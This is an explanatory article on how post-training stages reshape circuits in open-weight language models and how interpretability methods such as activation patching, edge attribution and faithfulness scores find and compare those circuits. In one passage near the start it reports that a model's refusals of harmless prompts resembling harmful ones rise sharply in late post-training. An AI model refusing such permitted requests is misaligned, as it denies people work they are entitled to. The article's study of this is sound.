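# How post-training changes the circuits of open-weight language models

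## Post-training stages and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of general text, which is called pretraining. They then turn it into an assistant through much shorter rounds of training, called post-training. Some developers publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, from several points during this process. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint, and the checkpoint from the end of pretraining is the base model.

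Two checkpoints of one model often behave differently, and when both are public, researchers can study what changed inside. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), which describes a family of models from Swiss public institutions, reports that refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rise sharply during the last part of post-training. The refusal rate alone doesn't show what changed inside the model. The later training may have built a new refusal mechanism, strengthened one that the base model already had, or widened the range of prompts that trigger it.

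### What each stage trains for

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, continues with preference training and ends with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using this order for the Think models in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 family, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million examples, preference training used 200,000 pairs of responses and reinforcement learning used roughly 105,000 prompts. The running example is the prompt "Rome is in France. True or false?"

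Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. Training lowers the loss, so SFT rewards a high probability on every token of the example. If the example reads "False. Rome is in Italy.", the word that settles the question is one token among several. The examples need not come from people: Ettinger and colleagues generated many of theirs with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two earlier reasoning models.

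Preference training often takes the form of direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the checkpoint from which the stage starts. For one pair, the loss that Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, set out is

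$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the two ratios. DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred response over the rejected one by more than the reference model does. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the likelihood of the rejected one drops further.

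Ettinger and colleagues found that SFT and DPO on much the same text had opposite effects on a model's benchmark scores. They paired responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the strong responses lowered a development checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The text used in a stage is therefore not enough to predict how the stage changes the model.

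In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against tests. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives answer $i$ the advantage

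$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative one. GRPO reinforces an answer for scoring better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers the Rome prompt eight times and gets four right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

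Ettinger and colleagues discard groups with identical rewards. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because they say this distorts the weight of very hard and very easy prompts. With one right answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples that answer's advantage, from 0.88 to 2.65. In the evenly split group, the division only doubles the advantage. Their reinforcement learning stage also includes chat prompts, with a language model judging the answers, so it goes somewhat beyond RLVR in the strict sense.

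Apertus 1.5 departs from the conventional order of stages by running reinforcement learning before DPO. The 8B model then goes through a fourth stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). A judge model compares each response with a published charter of values and writes feedback, and training moves the 8B model towards the token probabilities it produces when that feedback is in the prompt. Xu and colleagues also tried skipping reinforcement learning by applying online DPO, which forms its pairs from the model's own fresh responses, directly to the 8B model's SFT checkpoint. This raised the score on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1, compared with 85.8 for reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint. So another method could also have produced the gain that the release shows at the reinforcement learning stage.

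A stage difference is the change in a measured behaviour from one post-training checkpoint to the next. It may not match the stage's stated purpose. In the 7B models of OLMo 3, reinforcement learning raised the Think model's safety score from 67.7 to 70.7. It lowered the score from 89.9 to 87.6 in the Instruct model, which answers without written-out reasoning. Neither model's prompt set for reinforcement learning lists a safety category. The changes are small, and each score is an average over three evaluation runs, but the scores moved in opposite directions even though the two models share a base model and a sequence of training stages.

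### The parts that training can change

In the model families below, post-training changes the transformer's weights but not its architecture. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarizes how a transformer processes a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens and computes an internal state for each position in each of several dozen layers. The state at a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes its answer from the state at the last position after the final layer. In the Rome prompt, the last position is the question mark. "Rome" and "France" are several positions earlier, so information about them has to reach the question mark before the model can answer correctly.

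The state at a position is a vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. It starts out as a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer then adds to it twice, first through attention and then through an MLP (a multilayer perceptron):

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i).$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a contribution from layer 3 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

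Attention consists of many attention heads working side by side, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. A head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three kinds of vector. The current position $i$ supplies a query $q_i$; every position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

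$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a last matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. At the question mark, a head whose query matches the key at "France" might place 80 per cent of its weight there, and most of what it adds then comes from that position. Queries and keys determine where a head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Post-training could redirect the pattern to another word. It could equally leave the pattern untouched and change the content that the head carries, in which case a researcher who compared only attention patterns would see no difference.

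The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In the example, a head might first move information about "Rome" to the position of "France". An MLP there could then turn the combination into a signal that the city and country do not match, and a head in a later layer could move this signal to the question mark. This route is made up for illustration, and finding the one a given model uses takes experiments.

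After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the question mark and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, researchers often subtract the logit of "True" from the logit of "False". A difference of 2 means the model gives "False" about 7.4 times the probability of "True". Researchers can then measure how each component affects this difference, for example through activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run.

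A difference between checkpoints does not always appear where training caused it. A head in a late layer can produce different output after post-training even though its own weights have barely changed, because earlier layers now give it different input. Laubrock cites work that joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that changes in late layers can depend on changes to the computation in earlier ones.

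The prompt can differ as well. Assistants receive user text inside a chat template, which uses special tokens and layout to mark the user's and assistant's turns. The template adds token positions between the question and the answer, and a post-trained model does some of its computation at those positions. If a researcher gives the assistant the template and the base model bare text, the comparison varies the input as well as the weights.

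### Directions, probes and steering

Single numbers in the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers mostly work with directions. A direction is a vector in activation space (the space of a model's internal states) that corresponds to a property, such as the truth of a statement. A simple way to find one is to run a few hundred true and a few hundred false statements through the model, record the residual stream at the question mark, and subtract the false statements' average from the true statements' average.

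A linear probe tests for such a relation. It is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and predicts "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit it on some statements and check it on others. If it does well on the new statements, the activations contain information from which truth can be decoded. The model's answer may not depend on that information, since later layers may ignore it. Laubrock tests whether two checkpoints represent a property in the same way by fitting a probe on one and applying it to the other.

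In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observe how the output changes. If adding the truth direction at the question mark raises the logit of "True", the direction affects the answer and is not merely correlated with it. Laubrock explains that the size of the effect depends on the angle between the direction and the boundary at which the answer flips. A probe can therefore use a direction almost parallel to this boundary to separate true from false statements almost perfectly, even though steering along that direction hardly changes the answer.

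### Which checkpoints are public

Many developers release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the final weights but the training data and intermediate states stay private. Fully open releases share more. Xu and colleagues list five things a developer can open: weights, data, code, recipes and values, where values are the published principles behind the model's behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues publish the "model flow" of OLMo 3, which covers every stage, checkpoint and data point that went into the model.

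Model families with a checkpoint after each stage are the most useful for comparing stages. Tülu 3, also from the Allen Institute, has public post-training data and checkpoints, but it starts from Llama 3.1, for which Meta released the weights but not the pretraining data.

| Family | Public checkpoints, in order of training | Pretraining data public |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (on Llama 3.1) | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | no |
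| OLMo 2 | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | yes |
| OLMo 3 Think | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | yes |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | yes |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | base, RLVR | yes |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO, SDPO | yes |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO | yes |

The three OLMo 3 lines share one base model, which makes them useful to compare. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without prior SFT or DPO, and has separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. Researchers can use it to see what reinforcement learning does to a model that has not first learned to imitate an assistant.

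Some of these lines also have checkpoints from within a stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests 16 checkpoints of the 7B Think model: SFT, DPO, 13 points between steps 50 and 1,375 of reinforcement learning, and the final release. It uses the same 76 test tasks and scoring procedure each time, so only the checkpoint varies.

Even well-documented releases have gaps and oddities. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which uses the RL-Zero series, reports that the training step of the final RL-Zero model is undocumented, except that it comes after step 1,900. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think is a weighted average of two checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues trained with different learning rates, so no single training run passed through it. Xu and colleagues left SDPO, the last stage, out of the Apertus 70B release because it appeared to damage the model, most visibly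 in mathematics. They later traced the damage to a mismatch in tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs, and training was stable once they fixed the settings. Comparing the internals of the DPO model with those of the faulty SDPO model would therefore have shown, at least in part, the effects of that mismatch.

### Why the comparison needs a base model

If a researcher finds an attention head in a finished assistant that carries information about whether a statement is true to the position where the answer begins, that head may already have formed during pretraining. Only the base model can show whether it was already there. The checkpoints between base and assistant can then show at which stage it changed. For some prominent models, researchers can't make the first comparison. Ettinger and colleagues point out, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

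A base model may already have been trained on assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in OLMo 3's midtraining, a late phase of base model training, to prepare the model for post-training. A mechanism for answering questions in the OLMo 3 base model could therefore stem from material that other developers would reserve for SFT. Researchers can check this by searching OLMo 3's training data, but the same finding in Llama 3.1 would remain ambiguous because its training data isn't public.

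Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related models to find what changed between them. LessWrong's reference page *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a 2019 post about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. That post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes work by Olah's Clarity team on a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, which an overseer could use to follow how a model develops during training. The AI company Anthropic popularized the phrase in 2024 with a post on crosscoders, which are dictionaries of features trained on two or more models at once. Its interpretability team noted that programmers "review software in terms of incremental diffs" and hoped to review the safety of a new model in a similar way, by its changes from one already in use. Many researchers now use the term more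 narrowly, for studying what fine-tuning changes in a base model.

A programmer can read the lines of a software diff, but subtracting one checkpoint from another gives billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers must therefore first decide what unit of the network to compare.

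## What a circuit is and how one is found

Many researchers use the circuit as their unit of analysis. A circuit is a set of components and connections that causes a specified behaviour on a specified set of prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, describes it as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. A node is usually an attention head or an MLP. An edge connects one component to a later one that receives its output through the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that many circuit studies use, has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit in it may contain only a few hundred.

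Researchers have to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the kind of component before looking for a circuit. For the Rome prompt, the behaviour could be answering "False" to false statements about cities, and the prompts could be a few hundred such statements. The metric could be the logit of "False" minus the logit of "True", and the components could be heads and MLPs. Changing any of these can change the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, therefore treat "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates how much the kind of component matters. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs stayed much the same across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks also shared most of their MLPs. When the unit was a single MLP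 neuron, circuits were specific to the task but varied between examples.

A circuit is the set of components that produce or use a direction, which is a vector. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) computes a refusal direction, then uses separate experiments to find the layers, heads and MLPs that affect refusal. Like a direction, a successful probe doesn't identify a circuit, because it doesn't show which component supplied the information it decodes.

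Attention patterns can mislead too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, study heads that attend to the letter of a wrong option after a hint in the prompt points to it. The letter also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it only because the model is about to choose it. They therefore use attention only to describe the heads and base their causal claims on interventions.

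### Activation patching step by step

The basic intervention is activation patching. The procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) needs two matched prompts with different correct answers. Here, the clean prompt is "Rome is in France. True or false?" and the corrupted prompt replaces "France" with "Italy".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the metric.
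2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at the question mark, with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two prompts this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

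5. Do the same for the other components.

For example, if the metric, "False" minus "True", is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises it from −2 to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. If patching another head raises it only to −1.5, the recovery is 0.1. The recoveries of all components don't have to add up to 1, because an early component can act through a later one, and both recoveries then include the same effect.

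Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. A head that detects that the user has asked a true-or-false question does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment traces. With "Paris is in France" as the corrupted prompt, it would trace the city instead of the country.

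Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the version above denoising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component or edge, which becomes very slow in a model with billions of weights. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly:

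$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

For denoising, researchers take the gradient in the corrupted run. Attribution patching extends that slope in a straight line to the clean activation, so its estimate is wrong when the metric doesn't respond linearly. Suppose an activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the metric stays flat until the activation reaches 1, then rises by one point per unit. Exact patching would raise the metric by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. The softmax in an attention head produces flat stretches like this. Once the head has almost all its weight on one position, small changes to an activation hardly move the attention pattern, though fully replacing the activation might.

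Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two runs. In the example, the slopes at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average of 0.6 gives an estimate of 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares edge attribution patching (EAP) with EAP-IG, its integrated-gradients version, on circuits that keep 5 per cent of the edges. On a scale from 0 (the behaviour with everything disabled) to 1 (the full model's behaviour), all 69 EAP-IG circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. Of the 59 EAP circuits, 17 scored below 0.3, including four that scored no better than the fully disabled model. Flat stretches also affect EAP-IG, but EAP-GP, a variant meant to correct for them, did worse than EAP-IG when *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size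 Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested both. One of the test tasks was indirect object identification, which much of the circuit literature uses. In this task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Because of these errors, researchers often use the gradient only to choose which components to patch exactly. Nguyen and colleagues, who work with models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, first patch whole layers, then use attribution patching to rank the components of the most important layers. They measure the final effects by exactly patching the MLPs and the five highest-ranked heads.

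### Edges, masks and attribution graphs

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that responds to it. Path patching sends the change to only one chosen receiver. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head might affect the answer only through a later MLP, or it might affect the answer directly while the MLP adjusts the strength of the head's signal. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with ordinary patching, but they can with path patching, because only in the second is the head directly connected to the output.

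Edge-level methods apply this idea to the whole graph. ACDC, an early automated method, removes edges with little measured effect, while EAP uses gradients to score every edge. The resulting circuit is a list of edges, but many studies test it with all the outgoing connections of each selected component left in place. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

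ACDC and EAP assess edges one at a time. A learned mask assesses components together. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, give each attention head $h$ a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that blends its activation on the original prompt with its activation on a second, source prompt:

$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}.$$

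They then train these numbers, leaving the model's weights fixed, to minimize

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \tilde a) + \lambda \sum_h m_h,$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer that the swap should produce. The second term penalizes every head that the mask uses, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training gradually pushes each number towards 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 form the circuit. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on chemistry questions, the method selected 297 heads, or 51.6 per cent of all the heads in the model. This may reflect computation that is truly spread out, or a penalty too weak to exclude heads that contribute little. Either way, a set of that size does little to localize the behaviour.

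Attribution graphs use smaller units, called features. Researchers first train a transcoder for each MLP. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and approximates its output as a sum of a few active features, out of many thousands. Researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoders and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one equal to the first feature's activation times a constant. The graph connects the prompt's tokens to the active features and those features to the output logits, and researchers prune its weak connections. Transcoders are public for several open-weight models, so researchers can build graphs for those models without training their own. Each graph covers a single prompt. It also describes the modified model, with an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce,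 so researchers have to confirm it by intervening in the original model.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses one such confirmation, by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had found in an attribution graph, the answer became "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The intervention shows that these neurons affect the answer, but not whether the model needs all 18 or whether removing a different group would have the same effect.

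### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is disabled. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, $m(C)$ the metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ the metric with every component disabled. This is the recovery formula applied to a whole circuit. If the full model scores 3, the disabled model −2 and the circuit 2 (invented numbers again), the faithfulness is 0.8. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this score on four open-weight models and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent.

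The score can exceed 1 because some components work against the behaviour, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores. One measures how well the circuit performs the task, and the other, the circuit-model distance, measures how closely its performance matches the full model's.

Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour breaks down when researchers disable it and leave the rest of the model running. A component can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt of random words breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. When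 the model runs on the random words instead, restoring only the head's original output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's original output does, because it already includes the results of the earlier steps.

Redundancy produces the reverse pattern. If two heads each carry the verdict on Rome to the question mark and either one is enough, restoring one restores "False", but disabling one changes nothing. A researcher who tested only for necessity would miss both heads. In GPT-2 small, some backup heads do little on indirect object identification until researchers disable the main heads, and then partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2 points to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6.

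### Several circuits can fit one behaviour

More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour on a task, although researchers often write of "the" circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are unique, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit also had more than 500 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute in terms of logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations,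 but more than one remained.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show that it does. Later studies found the problem in pretrained language models too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, penalizing the reuse of edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96, and each got every test example right when all edges outside it were set to zero.

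Chen and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond to damage, but one of their measurements complicates this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 edges of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when much of the model around it is removed. The experiment shows that two very different sets of edges can each be sufficient, but not that the intact model uses both.

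Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using five models in Pythia, an open family with public training data. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialized for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and those circuits differed in function as well as structure. Similarly, two checkpoints whose circuits have different edges may still use the same mechanism.

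Yavuz studied the question that the Goodfire example leaves open, using models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each of about ten riddles per model, he selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Patching all 12 usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final step of the riddle to the intermediate one, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Where it did, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened mostly where the model had low confidence in its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

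Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it lets researchers predict or control the model, even if another explanation would do so too. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. But agreement between runs does not prove that a circuit is right. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a method called CEAP gives more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG, but not consistently more faithful ones.

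### How the test conditions affect the result

To disable a component, researchers can set its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt (resampling). The choice can reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B pick the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the 12 neurons from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so they supplied a constant that the model relies on and apparently no information about any particular country. Resampling revealed this, but the comparison with random neurons could not, because it only tested whether the 12 neurons mattered more than others.

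The choice also affects which circuit scores higher in a comparison. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the more faithful one also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. In a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 4.4 per cent of pairs under resampling and 53.4 per cent with zeros. For circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks, the rate under resampling was between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent. They argue that disabling the rest of the model gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive, so a circuit can score well by tolerating those inputs. In support, restoring selected normal signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. But their measure of which circuit is better also relies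 on resampling, which may make resampling look somewhat better than it is. To address such problems, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests each circuit in six ways, including whether the search gives a similar circuit on different samples of prompts.

A circuit may also be limited to the format in which researchers found it. Short prompts with one-word answers suit patching because the metric is simple and the token positions line up, but few people use an assistant that way. The heads that Gupta and colleagues identified with multiple-choice questions play only a modest role when the same kind of model gives free-form answers. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow prompts to find candidate components, then a wide range to confirm the circuit.

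Researchers use held-out prompts to test how far a result extends. Gupta and colleagues selected heads without using one type of hint. In the two models they tested, patching those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the wrong answers that this type of hint caused. The neurons Yavuz found kept their effect when he rephrased a riddle but had much less effect on other riddles, so they are not a general mechanism for two-step reasoning. Gupta and colleagues also compared their selected heads with random ones. In three models, sets of eight selected heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the wrong answers, while random sets of the same size reversed at most 8 per cent.

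### What the benchmarks measure

MIB applies such controls to circuit-finding methods. Mueller and colleagues test every method with the same tasks, matched prompts and metric. They also keep a private test set, which for indirect object identification contains names that do not appear in the public data. They measure each method's circuits at ten sizes and average the distance from perfect faithfulness. The table gives these averages for Llama 3.1 8B (0 is best).

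| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Synthetic multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Both edge-level methods do far better than random edges, and both do worst on the hard science questions. EAP matches EAP-IG here but often fails in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, so its reliability seems to depend on the model and task. Exact patching of single edges isn't always best. On indirect object identification in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49 and EAP-IG scored 0.02, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples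 because it takes so much compute, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are disabled together.

The benchmark also tests the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at separating the circuit's edges from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which two strategies worked particularly well: combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

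These benchmarks measure whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone understands what those components do. In the Rome example, a researcher might know that eight heads restore the answer "False" without knowing whether they carry information about the city, the country or the verdict. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what components do still largely depends on human analysis, and proposes a first benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

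## What it means for two checkpoints to share a circuit

Suppose a researcher finds eight attention heads behind the answer "False" in a base model and eight in the same model after SFT. The claim that both checkpoints use "the same circuit" can mean any of four things:

- The same components matter: disabling the same heads changes the answer in both checkpoints.
- The components play the same roles: a head that carries the country to the question mark in one checkpoint also carries the country in the other, and not, say, the verdict.
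- The weights are interchangeable: copying a head's weights from one checkpoint into the other leaves the answer as it was.
- The activations are interchangeable: replacing an internal state with its value from the other checkpoint, on the same prompt, leaves the answer as it was.

Two checkpoints can share a circuit in any one of these senses but not in another. In Gemma 2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found exactly the same heads and MLPs in the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification, even though its neuron-level circuits were specific to each task. That comparison was between two tasks in one model, but two checkpoints could also use the same components for different computations.

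Weights can also be interchangeable between two checkpoints where activations are not, and vice versa. If a head's output differs only because SFT changed an earlier MLP, copying the head's weights from one checkpoint to the other changes nothing, but patching its output may change the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026) report the opposite case in *KV-Cache Patching*, where they fine-tuned models to convert Georgian words into phonetic spelling. The fine-tuned models kept most of this skill when they used the base models' stored states of the prompt, so those activations were largely interchangeable. The base models gained only part of the skill from the fine-tuned models' stored states, which shows that the weights were not interchangeable.

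### Counting shared components

Let $A$ be the set of heads in the earlier checkpoint's circuit and $B$ the set in the later one's. Retention is the share of the earlier circuit that survives, and Jaccard overlap compares the shared heads with all heads that appear in either circuit:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two eight-head circuits share six heads, retention is 0.75 and the Jaccard overlap is 6/10 = 0.6. Retention does not count heads that the later circuit adds, so a later circuit of 500 heads that included all eight original ones would have a retention of 1 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.016.

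Both numbers need comparing with chance. Two random sets of sizes $a$ and $b$, drawn from $N$ heads, share $ab/N$ heads on average, and the probability that they share exactly $k$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{a}{k}\binom{N-a}{b-k}}{\binom{N}{b}}.$$

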